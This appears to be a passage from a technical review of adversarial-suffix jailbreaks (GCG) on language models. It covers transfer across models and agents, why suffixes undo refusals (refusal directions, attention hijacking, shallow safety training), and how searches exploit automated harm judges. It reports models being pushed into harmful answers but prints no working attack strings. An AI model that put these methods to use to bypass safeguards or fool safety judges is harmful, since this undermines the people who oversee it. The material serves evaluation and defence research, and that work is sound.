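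Zou and colleagues had reported that their suffix worked on several models, including Llama-2. The two studies chose requests differently, and AdvBench is repetitive, with 25 of its requests containing the word "bomb". Zou and colleagues also judged responses by automatically checking for stock refusal phrases, while Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content.

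The three families that resisted most, Llama-2, Gemma and Starling, had all gone through preference training, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Models fine-tuned only on example answers were much more susceptible. Preference training can't be the whole explanation, though, because suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 despite its preference training and sometimes failed on OpenChat-3.5-7B, which had none.

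Suffixes didn't transfer even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2. But those optimised on the 13B model raised the attack success rate on that same model by an average of only 4 percentage points, and two of the three got no harmful answers from it after 24 hours of searching. Their failure on the 7B model is therefore weak evidence about transfer.

Meade and colleagues trained a model that complicates the distillation explanation. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on conversations that included answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. On five sets of harmful requests without suffixes, this copy gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time and Llama-2-7B-Chat never did. GCG found effective suffixes for the copy within the first few steps, but finding them for Llama-2-7B-Chat was much harder. Suffixes optimised on the copy, like those from the other source models tested, rarely or never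 transferred to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training on another model's answers can increase transfer, as Angell and colleagues found, but it doesn't guarantee any.

Transfer can also depend on direction. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four open models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was harder to search, worked better on Qwen2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. A symmetrical measure of similarity between models can't explain this difference. The best predictor of transfer was how far a suffix moved the model's internal state away from the pattern associated with refusing. One simple reading is that a suffix strong enough to overcome a firm refusal can also overcome a weak one, but not the reverse. Qwen's suffixes succeeded on Llama too rarely for Ball and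 colleagues to test which suffix properties mattered in that direction.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In later tests, success rates on closed models were mostly low, with GPT-3.5 the main exception. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that GCG suffixes succeeded 98.33% of the time on GPT-3.5, 12.67% on GPT-4o and 1.33% on Claude Sonnet 4. Repeated attempts raised the rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 only to 15% and 2%.

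The agent experiments found a similar divide. The suffixes from Qwen3-4B kept much of their effect on Qwen3-32B but succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the universal suffixes succeeded 7.7% of the time and the single-task ones 1.9%. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* used only cases in which the search had succeeded on Qwen3-4B, so the low rates can't be explained by suffixes that had already failed there. The researchers conclude that the suffixes are largely specific to a family of models, although the failures within the Llama-2 family show that suffixes don't always transfer between models of the same family.

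*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reported the opposite pattern. GCG succeeded on only 9% of requests on Llama-2, but the same suffixes succeeded on 15.5% on GPT-3.5 and 17% on GPT-4. The paper presents this as evidence that different models share weaknesses. However, the two GPT models might have answered some of those requests without a suffix. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 complied with 8% of requests that had no suffix, so the suffixes' effect on GPT-4 could be much smaller than 17% suggests.

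Success rates on GPT-3.5 alone range from 15.5% to 98.33%. The studies used different requests and judges, and OpenAI may have changed the model between them. The source model probably matters too, since the low figure comes from suffixes optimised on Llama-2, which has no special connection to ChatGPT.

The search's success rate on the source model also varies widely. In *AnchorRep* (2026), which tests transfer from 20 source models, GCG succeeded on 77% of requests with Mistral and on 5% with Llama-3-8B. An evaluator who used only Llama-3-8B would have few working suffixes to try on other models. Transfer could still exceed 5%, because Ball and colleagues found suffixes that failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on other requests.

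### What an evaluator can conclude

A successful transfer is direct evidence about the model that received the prompt. Claude 2 answered none of the 388 requests without a suffix and about eight with one, which shows that it could produce such answers and that people without access to its weights could obtain them. If a model already answers some requests without a suffix, the evaluator has to subtract those from the count. Success on one closed model is weak evidence about another, as the results for GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 show.

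A failed transfer shows only that those prompts failed on that system. The prompts may have worked poorly on the source model or overfitted to it, the two models may have too little in common, or a filter may have stopped the prompts before they reached the model. The developer may also have patched the model against published suffixes, which is one reason Meade and colleagues drew few conclusions from closed models. They claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find suffixes that transfer to preference-trained models, not that no such suffixes exist.

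A model can resist transferred suffixes and still be vulnerable to one optimised on it directly, as Llama-2-7B-Chat appears to be. Suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco did not raise the attack success rate on it in the 2024 tests, but when Zou and colleagues ran GCG on the model itself, a single suffix succeeded on 84% of held-out requests. The use of different judges explains some of the gap, and Meade and colleagues' results varied widely when they repeated the direct search. An evaluator with only black-box access would have seen only the failed transfer, because the direct search requires the model's weights. For a closed model, only the developer or someone given the weights by the developer can run that search.

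## Why a short suffix can undo a refusal

A universal suffix has only 20 tokens, too few to teach a model to answer a hundred different requests. The model must already have been able to answer them, and the suffix must have disrupted whatever normally makes it refuse. Studies of models' internals have since traced much of this disruption to a short stretch of text, from the end of the request to the first few words of the answer.

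### Safety training and the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes how answers begin. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opens with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. To test the effect of the opening alone, the researchers used the base version of the model, which has had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when they made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can learn from ordinary writing that text which opens with a refusal seldom goes on to comply.

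Training can therefore make a model pass safety tests by changing little more than the opening of its replies. Qi and colleagues compared two chat models with their base versions, token by token, on a set of harmful answers. The next-token probabilities differed far more at the first few tokens than later. The researchers attribute this to the training data, because people who write example answers don't begin a harmful reply and then refuse halfway through. Training that scores the model's own replies has a similar gap, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that training would need to penalise.

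Suppose that the chat model that declines all requests for verse had, before this training, begun to comply with probability 0.8 and, once it had begun, finished the limerick with probability 0.9. It would have produced a limerick 72% of the time. Training that lowers only the probability of beginning, to 0.0001, reduces the total to about one in 11,000, and the model looks safe. But a suffix that restores the probability of beginning to 0.8 restores the total to 72%. If training had also lowered the probability of finishing to 0.01, the same suffix would produce a limerick only 0.8% of the time.

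Qi and colleagues tested this by further training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through. They also included ordinary instructions in the training so that the model would stay useful. They then compared this model with the original under two attacks, one that supplied the start of a harmful answer and one that used GCG.

| Test | Harmful answers, original model | Harmful answers, retrained model |
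|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The large drops support the shallow-training account, but the last two rows suggest it is incomplete. If a suffix only secured a compliant opening, the retrained model should recover about as well as it does from a supplied opening, and GCG should succeed less than 5% of the time. It succeeds about four times that often. Some of the difference may come from the tests, since the retraining examples closely resemble the supplied openings and include no suffixes. A suffix also stays in the prompt while the model writes, so it can keep affecting later tokens.

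Safety training doesn't have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a staged version and found that the staged version suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly, averaged over three models. A model that continues a harmful answer may also still have information that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal states separate harmful from harmless text more clearly as an answer gets longer. However, the signal is clear only when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn and read the state there, and it is much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer.

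### A direction for refusal

Something must already favour refusal before the model writes its first word. As a model reads, each layer computes an activation, a list of numbers, for every token. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, then took the difference:

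refusal direction = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests

They computed this at every layer and at each template token, the markers that chat software places between the user's text and the answer. For each model, they kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests.

In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, erasing this component from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma-7B replied that yoga could be dangerous. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the component changed the behaviour.

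To test how a suffix affects this direction, Arditi and colleagues took a suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat and ran each of 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with random tokens of the same length. Just before the answer, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction both for the requests alone and for those with random tokens. With the optimised suffix, they looked much like the activations for harmless requests.

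The researchers then examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. These eight normally drew mostly on the request, but with the suffix added they drew on the suffix instead and contributed much less to refusal.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that one suffix on one small model is thin evidence for a general mechanism, and that the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers some support from another method. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, some of which correspond to harm. The more a suffix token suppressed refusal by itself, the less turning down the harm features suppressed it further, as one would expect if both interventions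 acted on the same pathway. But GCG didn't work on either of the study's two models, so the suffixes came from an existing collection.

### Drawing attention away from the request

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) ran a much larger study of suffixes in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each optimised on a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

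To trace how the suffix influences the answer, researchers took 1,000 prompts that had succeeded and blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Blocking attention to the template tokens almost always restored the refusal, while blocking attention to other groups, such as the answer's opening, did so only occasionally. The researchers then supplied a compliant opening, so the suffix no longer had to produce one. For most suffixes, blocking attention to the template tokens still turned more than 60% of successes into failures. Suffixes therefore do more than secure the opening, which helps explain why GCG kept some of its success against the retrained Llama-2 model.

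The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair made the same request, but one failed and the other succeeded. Copying the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one made most of the failed prompts succeed. Also copying the output at the first few answer tokens helped only slightly more.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the suffix's influence with a dominance score. At the last template token, each layer adds up what attention brings in from all the earlier tokens. The score for any part of the prompt is its share of that total:

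dominance = (contribution · total) / (total · total)

If the total is (4, 2), with (3.5, 1) from the suffix and (0.5, 1) from the request, the suffix scores 16/20 = 0.8 and the request 4/20 = 0.2. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same.

Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as any other kind of added text in the study, including random words, historical facts, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. The influence of the request itself almost disappeared. Weakening the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens reduced GCG's success from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models, which again suggests that the effect is causal.

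Dominance also helps explain why some suffixes are more universal than others. Across 350 suffixes, dominance at layer 20 had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests on which a suffix worked. The relationship persisted among prompts the model had refused, so it doesn't simply reflect success. But it accounts for only about 30% of the variation in ranks, and dominance measures how much a suffix contributes without identifying what it contributes.

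### How the accounts fit together

The three accounts may describe successive stages of one process. The suffix draws attention at the template tokens away from the request, so the activations there contain less of the refusal direction. The model then becomes less likely to open with a refusal, and shallow training does little to stop it from complying once it has opened without one. No experiment here follows the same suffixes through all three stages, and the evidence is weakest for the middle stage.

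It is still unclear why particular tokens attract so much attention, or how the model can answer a request that has almost no influence left. A plausible explanation for the second is that the request loses its influence only on the template tokens. Each token of the answer can attend to the request directly, and the opening that GCG usually targets repeats the request.

Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies that found several directions related to refusal, and another study that separated a model's representation of harm from refusal. This separation could resolve a conflict that Arditi and colleagues noted between their results and earlier work, which found that suffixes barely alter the representation of harm. A suffix might leave that representation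 intact but prevent it from leading to a refusal. However, Rodríguez and colleagues found that the harm and refusal directions were closely aligned where they could measure both, so any separation is incomplete.

### Requests that arrive through a tool

Rodríguez and colleagues gave eight open models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and with software tools for carrying them out. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of the requests in conversation, but only 9.6% when it had a suitable tool and an instruction to use it. Gemma-4-12B's refusal rate fell the least, from 93.5% to 78.0%.

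The models still represented the harm in tool requests. A direction computed from conversations ranked harmful tool requests above harmless ones 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. But at the same measured level of harm, the models refused less often in the tool setting than in conversations, so the signal had to be stronger to produce a refusal.

Rodríguez and colleagues also used GCG to measure how firmly the models refused. They selected requests that a model refused in both settings, ran the search for up to 40 steps, and recorded when the model stopped refusing.

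| Model | Flipped within 40 steps, tool | Flipped within 40 steps, conversation | Median steps, tool | Median steps, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 92% | 25% | 10 | over 40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 8% | 20 | over 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 0% | 6 | over 40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100% | 0% | 2 | over 40 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 100% | 92% | 2 | 4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20% | 0% | over 40 | over 40 |
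| Gemma-4-31B | 25% | 0% | over 40 | over 40 |

Counting search steps gives more information than recording success or failure, because two models that both refuse a request can require very different numbers of steps before they comply. Llama-3.1-70B refused all the selected requests in both settings, but in the tool setting the search typically needed only two steps.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Most of the percentages are multiples of a twelfth, which suggests only about a dozen requests per model. The search also targeted a tool call in one setting and a written answer in the other, and the tool call may be easier to elicit. It ran for 40 steps, less than a tenth of the original GCG run, so a longer search might succeed where the conversation column shows zeros.

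### Suffixes that imitate an internal change

If a suffix works by moving activations in some direction, it should be possible to choose the direction first and search for a suffix that produces it. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis from ETH Zürich, tried this with a harmless behaviour, answering English questions in German. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Here it was the average difference between activations for German and English text. The search kept GCG's procedure but replaced the target opening with a target state:

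loss = sum of ‖activation with the suffix − activation with the steering vector‖²

The sum runs over the template tokens at four layers. Adding the vector directly made Gemma-2-2B answer in German on 90% of 30 prompts. The suffixes did so on 86.7%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary GCG, which optimises for a fixed German opening.

The thesis also did the reverse, recovering a vector by averaging the changes that the suffixes caused in the activations. Adding this vector at double strength, with no suffix, produced German answers 80% of the time, so the suffix and the internal change are close to interchangeable for this behaviour.

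The suffixes worked less well for refusal. With a vector pointing away from refusal, the suffixes for Gemma-2-2B removed stock refusal phrases from 90.9% of answers to 22 harmful requests, but a classifier judged only 27.3% of the answers harmful. When the vector was added directly, 81.8% of answers had no stock refusal phrases and 50% were judged harmful. Reducing the activations' similarity to a refusal therefore doesn't guarantee that the model complies. The thesis changed activations only at the template tokens and four layers, a narrower intervention than the one Arditi and colleagues used, and most of its results come from a single random seed.

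### Whether some prompt must always work

These experiments concern particular models. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument: if training leaves an unwanted behaviour with any weight at all, some prompt can bring it out. They describe the model's distribution over text, *P*, as a mixture of an ill-behaved component and a well-behaved one:

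*P* = *α* *P*₋ + (1 − *α*) *P*₊

Here *α* is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model reads any prompt. Good training makes *α* very small, but a prompt changes the weights. After a text *s*, Bayes' rule gives the odds of the ill-behaved component as

*α* / (1 − *α*) × *P*₋(*s*) / *P*₊(*s*)

Suppose the unwanted behaviour is writing verse and *α* is one in a million. If each sentence of the prompt is ten times as probable under the verse component, six sentences make the odds about even, and nine make them about 1,000 to 1. If *α* were a thousand times smaller, the prompt would need only three more sentences to reach the same odds. On this view, after training makes a behaviour rarer, a longer prompt can still elicit it.

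The proof assumes that every sentence has a true score between −1 and +1 for the behaviour, and that the ill-behaved component has a negative expected score. It also assumes that this component remains distinguishable from the other however long the text becomes, so that each new sentence adds on average at least a fixed amount, *β*, to the logarithm of the odds. Finally, it assumes that the prompt can be as long as necessary. The prompted model's expected score can then get arbitrarily close to that of the ill-behaved component. With further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues extend the result to models with a protective instruction before the user's text and to conversations over several turns.

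The most questionable assumption is that a persistent ill-behaved component exists. If a model's next sentence has a non-zero probability of being bad, but never more than 1% whatever text comes before it, then no prompt can make a bad sentence likely. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a model has no component of the required kind. Ten bad sentences in a row would have a probability of at most 10⁻²⁰, so a component with a weight of one in a million could produce such a run at most once in 10¹⁴ attempts, which is too rare for it to count as persistently ill-behaved. The proof therefore doesn't establish the popular claim that any behaviour with a non-zero probability has a prompt that triggers it.

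Experiments can test whether real models resemble the mixture or the imaginary model. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued it 57% of the time, which looks more like the mixture. The retrained version did so 4.5% of the time, which is closer to the imaginary model, though GCG's success shows that other prompts could still raise the rate.

Another weakness is that the necessary prompt may exceed the model's input limit if *β* is small. The scoring is also crude, since harmful instructions can consist entirely of sentences that look innocent separately. However, the proof shows how to construct the prompts as well as that they exist, and Wolf and colleagues used this method on LLaMA models. They also found preliminary signs that training on human preferences makes unwanted behaviour more distinguishable, which in their framework would make it easier to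 elicit.

None of this explains why GCG's suffixes are so short, since the proof relies on accumulating evidence over many sentences. But the formula does allow short suffixes, because only the ratio *P*₋(*s*)/*P*₊(*s*) matters. A string can be extremely improbable under both components and still change the odds a lot.

### Suppressed behaviour or strange inputs

Safety training may suppress behaviour without removing it. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment by Qi and colleagues that involved no attack. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on SAMSum, a harmless dataset of summarised conversations, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Summaries of everyday chats can't have taught it those answers. Gemma-7B's rate barely changed, from 1.8% to 2.0%, so the suppression is more fragile in some models than in others.

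The other reading is that suffixes work because they are unlike anything in the training data. The model's response to them may therefore be arbitrary and reveal little about how it treats ordinary requests. The dominance scores support this reading, because even a handwritten jailbreak had far less influence than a GCG suffix. So does the inconsistent transfer between models, which suggests that many suffixes exploit details of one network.

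An unreadable prompt can still be meaningful to the model. Cardoso and colleagues asked three raters how clearly GCG's prompts expressed the internal feature they were meant to activate. Across 60 features, the ratings correlated with activation strength at 0.645, and prompts that outperformed every known example from ordinary text were overwhelmingly interpretable. In the ETH thesis, finished suffixes for eliciting German still produced German answers 70% of the time on Gemma-2-2B and 93.3% on Llama-3.2-3B after GPT-5.5 rewrote them as fluent text. When a weaker model did the rewriting, the rate on Gemma was zero. For suffixes aimed at refusal, rewriting during the search generally reduced success. Comparing results for feature activation and refusal calls for caution because, as Cardoso and colleagues suggest, a search aimed at one feature has a single internal target, while a search for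 compliance can succeed through several mechanisms.

The two readings are compatible, because one concerns where the answer comes from and the other how the suffix elicits it. The evidence for retained behaviour is stronger. A 20-token suffix doesn't contain the answers, and refusals also weaken on ordinary inputs. When Rodríguez and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B the relevant tools and told it to reply in prose, its refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 55.1%. The strangeness of the input still matters to an evaluator, because a mechanism that depends on extreme attention to gibberish may have little in common with whatever makes the model give an ordinary user the same answer.

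## Deciding whether a found prompt is a real failure

Published success rates for GCG on Llama-2 range from 9% to 88%. The studies used different requests, search settings and judges. A judge is the rule, person or program that decides whether an output shows the target behaviour. Every judge makes mistakes, and a search tends to find prompts whose outputs the judge gets wrong.

### Five kinds of judge

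In the earlier example, where a chat model trained to decline all requests for verse is asked for a limerick about a teapot, each of the usual judges would accept some outputs that contain no limerick and reject some that do.

| Judge | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with "There once was a teapot of tin" | That line, followed by "is how one might begin, but I don't write verse" | A limerick with another first line |
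| Absence of refusal phrases | "Sure, here is a limerick about a teapot:" and then nothing | "I apologize for the delay!" and then a limerick |
| Human reader | Five short lines that don't rhyme, read in a hurry | A limerick in a language the reader doesn't know |
| Classifier trained to detect verse | A refusal that quotes a nursery rhyme | A limerick laid out as a paragraph of prose |
| Language model | A long, confident description of a limerick | A limerick so rude that the judge model declines to assess it |

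Exact match suits a search for one fixed string, such as one of the harmful strings in AdvBench. Judging whether a model complied with a request requires a looser test. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes the automatic rule common in early studies, which counts an output as a success unless it begins with a phrase from a fixed list of refusals.

This rule takes little compute and is reproducible, but it works poorly for GCG. GCG's loss already rewards a suffix for making the model open with "Sure, here is", so checking the opening mostly confirms that the optimiser worked. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared the rule with the majority vote of three experts. The rule matched the vote on about 80% of outputs, but it accepted 23% of those the experts had rejected. A small classifier built on BERT was too strict, missing 74%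 of the real successes.

Classifiers that detect toxic language don't measure whether a model has answered a harmful request, which is what the evaluator needs to know. Mu points out that an output can be abusive without answering the request, and that a harmful answer can use neutral language.

A language model used as a judge can take the request into account, but it can also make surprising mistakes. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o judged whether answers to questions were correct and accepted answers consisting only of punctuation, such as a single colon, in up to 35% of cases. The test covered correctness rather than safety, but evaluators use the same kind of model for both.

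Researchers usually measure the other judges against human readers, who don't always agree either. For one dataset that Mu used, three people labelled each of 400 outputs as a failed, partial or successful attempt. Their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of a judge's apparent errors are therefore probably errors in the human labels.

### HarmBench and StrongREJECT

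Two benchmarks from 2024 were meant to standardise evaluation. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work. They found that changing how many tokens the model writes could alter the success rate by up to 30% when the judge looked for refusal phrases. For example, a model that agrees to a request but backs out in its third sentence looks compliant if its output is cut off after twenty tokens. HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens, uses greedy decoding, and supplies its own judge, a Llama 2 13B model fine-tuned for the task.

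HarmBench counts any clear attempt at the behaviour as a success, even a bad one. The instructions published with the *HarmBench Classifiers* tell the judge to accept code with errors but reject an output that only discusses the behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues chose this criterion to keep a model's safety separate from its ability.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to know how much an output would help someone. Their judge is a language model that decides whether the output is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

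score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model writes five clumsy lines about a teapot that don't rhyme. HarmBench would count a success. A StrongREJECT judge might rate the lines 2 for specific and 3 for convincing, which rescale to 0.25 and 0.5 and give a score of 0.375. If the evaluator is asking whether the training against verse held, HarmBench has the better answer. StrongREJECT is more informative about what a user would gain.

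One paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and printed the beginning of an answer that looked dangerous. When Souly and colleagues later tried to reproduce the result and read the outputs in full, they found them mostly vacuous or incoherent.

They then compared several judges' scores with human ratings on 1,361 outputs, taking the median of five human ratings as the correct score. They also checked whether each judge ranked attacks on GPT-3.5 in the same order as people did.

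| Judge | Average error (scale of 0 to 1) | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The phrase list overstated success by almost half the scale, and its ranking of the methods was, if anything, reversed. One reason may be that the methods that best prevent refusals also damage the answers. Souly and colleagues tested this on Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed, which answers harmful requests without these methods. The methods that most reduced refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. A judge that only looks for refusals would therefore score some of the methods that produce the least useful text highest.

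### How often newer judges are wrong

Mu tested six judges on two datasets of outputs that people had already labelled, using the same language model for the five judges that need one. JADES, which breaks each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the output on each, did best on the dataset that includes refusals. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of outputs, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench. The same team built JADES and that dataset, but JADES also came first on the other dataset.

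Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is when real successes are uncommon. Mu's other dataset has 330 outputs, none of them refusals, and people labelled 73 as successes. The judge from JailbreakBench, which asks a model for a single overall verdict, was right 85.5% of the time, but rejecting every output would have been right 78% of the time. Mu's figures imply that this judge accepted 85 outputs, 30 of them wrongly.

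*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The researchers ran five attack methods, including GCG, on four open models and had people label 6,642 outputs that a small StrongREJECT judge had scored as harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 (22%) were actually harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that number, apparently having swapped the two percentages.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges had an average accuracy only slightly above 50%. The labellers counted partial compliance as harmful and didn't require instructions to work, so strict labelling doesn't explain these results.

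The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out every output that the StrongREJECT judge had rejected, including most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The near-chance accuracy it reports is for the difficult outputs that remained, and an evaluator at the end of a search also has mostly difficult outputs.

### Thirty alarms, five failures

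Even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when real failures are scarce. Suppose a search returns 500 candidate prompts, of which 5 make the model write verse. The judge catches all 5 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 495, which is about 25. It therefore reports about 30 failures, and the share that are real, called its precision, is

5 / (5 + 0.05 × 495) ≈ 17%

The true success rate is 1%, so an evaluator who reported 6% would be overstating it sixfold. If the judge had the phrase list's 23% error rate, it would flag about 119 prompts, and only 4% of them would be real failures. For half the flagged prompts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1%.

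*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which in this example gives the correct 1%. The correction works only if the evaluator measures precision on outputs from the same attack and model, because precision varies a good deal between attacks and models. The correction also ignores failures the judge missed. With only 30 flagged prompts, reading all the outputs is simpler.

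### How a search exploits its judge

The example assumes that the judge's mistakes are random. They aren't random when the judge's score guides the search, because the search keeps the highest-scoring prompts whether or not those scores are correct.

Suppose the judge's scores for outputs without verse follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while real verse typically scores 3. A single output without verse will score above 3 only about once in 740 attempts. But the best of 500 such outputs will score about 3.0 on average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9, which is higher than typical verse. An optimiser can push these false scores even higher because it builds each new candidate from the last high-scoring one. Once it finds wording whose outputs the judge wrongly scores highly, it keeps refining that wording.

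Jones and colleagues kept neural toxicity classifiers out of ARCA's objective because the search could exploit the countless combinations of tokens that might confuse a classifier. Instead, they summed scores that a BERT-based classifier had given to each token on its own before the search began. The search could then exploit only the errors in that fixed list of scores.

A search can exploit a judge without using its score at every step. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, samples up to 10,000 outputs per request and counts as a success if the judge accepts any of them. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after correcting for precision. The study also tested a version of GCG that uses a judge's score during the search. On the outputs this version got from Llama-3.1-8B, a judge called JailJudge did slightly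 worse than chance at telling harmful responses from harmless ones.

The usual remedy is to keep a second judge out of the search and use it only on the results. Suppose that, in the example of 500 prompts, the second judge also catches every real failure and has a 5% false alarm rate. If its false alarms are unrelated to the first judge's, about one of the 25 false alarms would remain, and about 80% of the remaining prompts would be real failures. But if it repeats 60% of the first judge's mistakes, 15 false alarms would remain and the share would fall to 25%.

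Different judges make some of the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on outputs that all the other judges had misjudged, and agreement among judges was a poor guide to whether they were right. Mazeika and colleagues suggest first testing a judge on outputs likely to confuse it, such as a refusal followed by compliance, a random harmless paragraph, or a harmful answer to a different request. Many previously used judges did badly on these.

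### One output or many

The 500 prompts had one greedy output each. Suppose the evaluator instead samples eight outputs per prompt and counts a failure if the judge flags any of them, as Zou and colleagues did for PaLM-2. A prompt that never produces verse then has a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of a false alarm. The judge would flag about 167 such prompts along with the 5 real failures, so fewer than 3% of the flagged prompts would be real failures.

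Requiring at least four of the eight outputs to be flagged would remove nearly all of these false alarms. It would keep a prompt that produces verse 80% of the time, but it would usually discard one that does so 10% of the time, which may be the rare behaviour the evaluator is looking for. Reporting the number of confirmed outputs out of eight avoids the need to choose a cut-off.

This arithmetic treats the judge's errors on the eight outputs as independent. If a suffix makes the model write a kind of gibberish that the judge always misclassifies as verse, all eight outputs will be flagged, and sampling more outputs won't reveal the error.

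### Requests inside and outside the search

A universal suffix can also look better than it is because the search chose it for its results on particular requests. Suppose 500 candidate suffixes each have a 20% chance of working on any request, and the search tests them all on the same 25 requests. The average suffix works on 5. If the results are independent, the best of the 500 will usually work on 11 or 12, an apparent success rate of 44% or 48%. Its chance of working on a new request is still 20%.

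Testing on held-out requests reveals this kind of luck. GCG's universal suffix for Llama-2 did almost as well on them as on the requests used in the search, so selection explains little of that result. HarmBench sets aside 410 of its 510 behaviours for testing and forbids developers of attacks and defences to tune on them. However, held-out requests don't reveal a judge's mistakes, because a suffix that produces gibberish that misleads the judge on 25 requests may well do the same on the next hundred.

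### What to report

Someone who wasn't involved in the search should be able to rerun the prompt and check the verdict. For that, a report of a found failure should state:

- the model's exact version, its system instructions and chat format, and the prompt as both text and tokens, with access restricted if the prompt works on a model in use;
- whether decoding was greedy or sampled, the sampling settings and maximum length, and how many of the outputs showed the behaviour;
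- the complete outputs, since an excerpt can make a useless answer look dangerous;
- the definition of the behaviour, including whether an unsuccessful attempt counts;
- the judge and its threshold, whether the search used its scores, and its error rates on hand-labelled outputs from the same search, including some that it rejected;
- how many candidates the search tried, how many the judge flagged, and how many of those a person confirmed;
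- for a suffix, the results on held-out requests, alongside results for the same requests with no suffix and with random tokens of the same length.

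## What it means when a search finds nothing

Anyone with the same model can check a reported failure by rerunning the prompt, but a search that finds nothing leaves no prompt to rerun. An empty result looks the same whether the model lacks the behaviour or the search missed it. To judge which is more likely, an evaluator needs to know how searches miss failures and how often this search misses behaviour known to be present.

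### How a search misses a failure

Suppose the chat model trained to decline verse still writes a limerick after certain prompts, but a GCG search finds none of those prompts. The search could have failed for at least five reasons.

| Cause | What happens in the search for verse | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak optimiser | Every run gets stuck at a prompt that no single replacement improves | Another optimiser reaches a lower loss |
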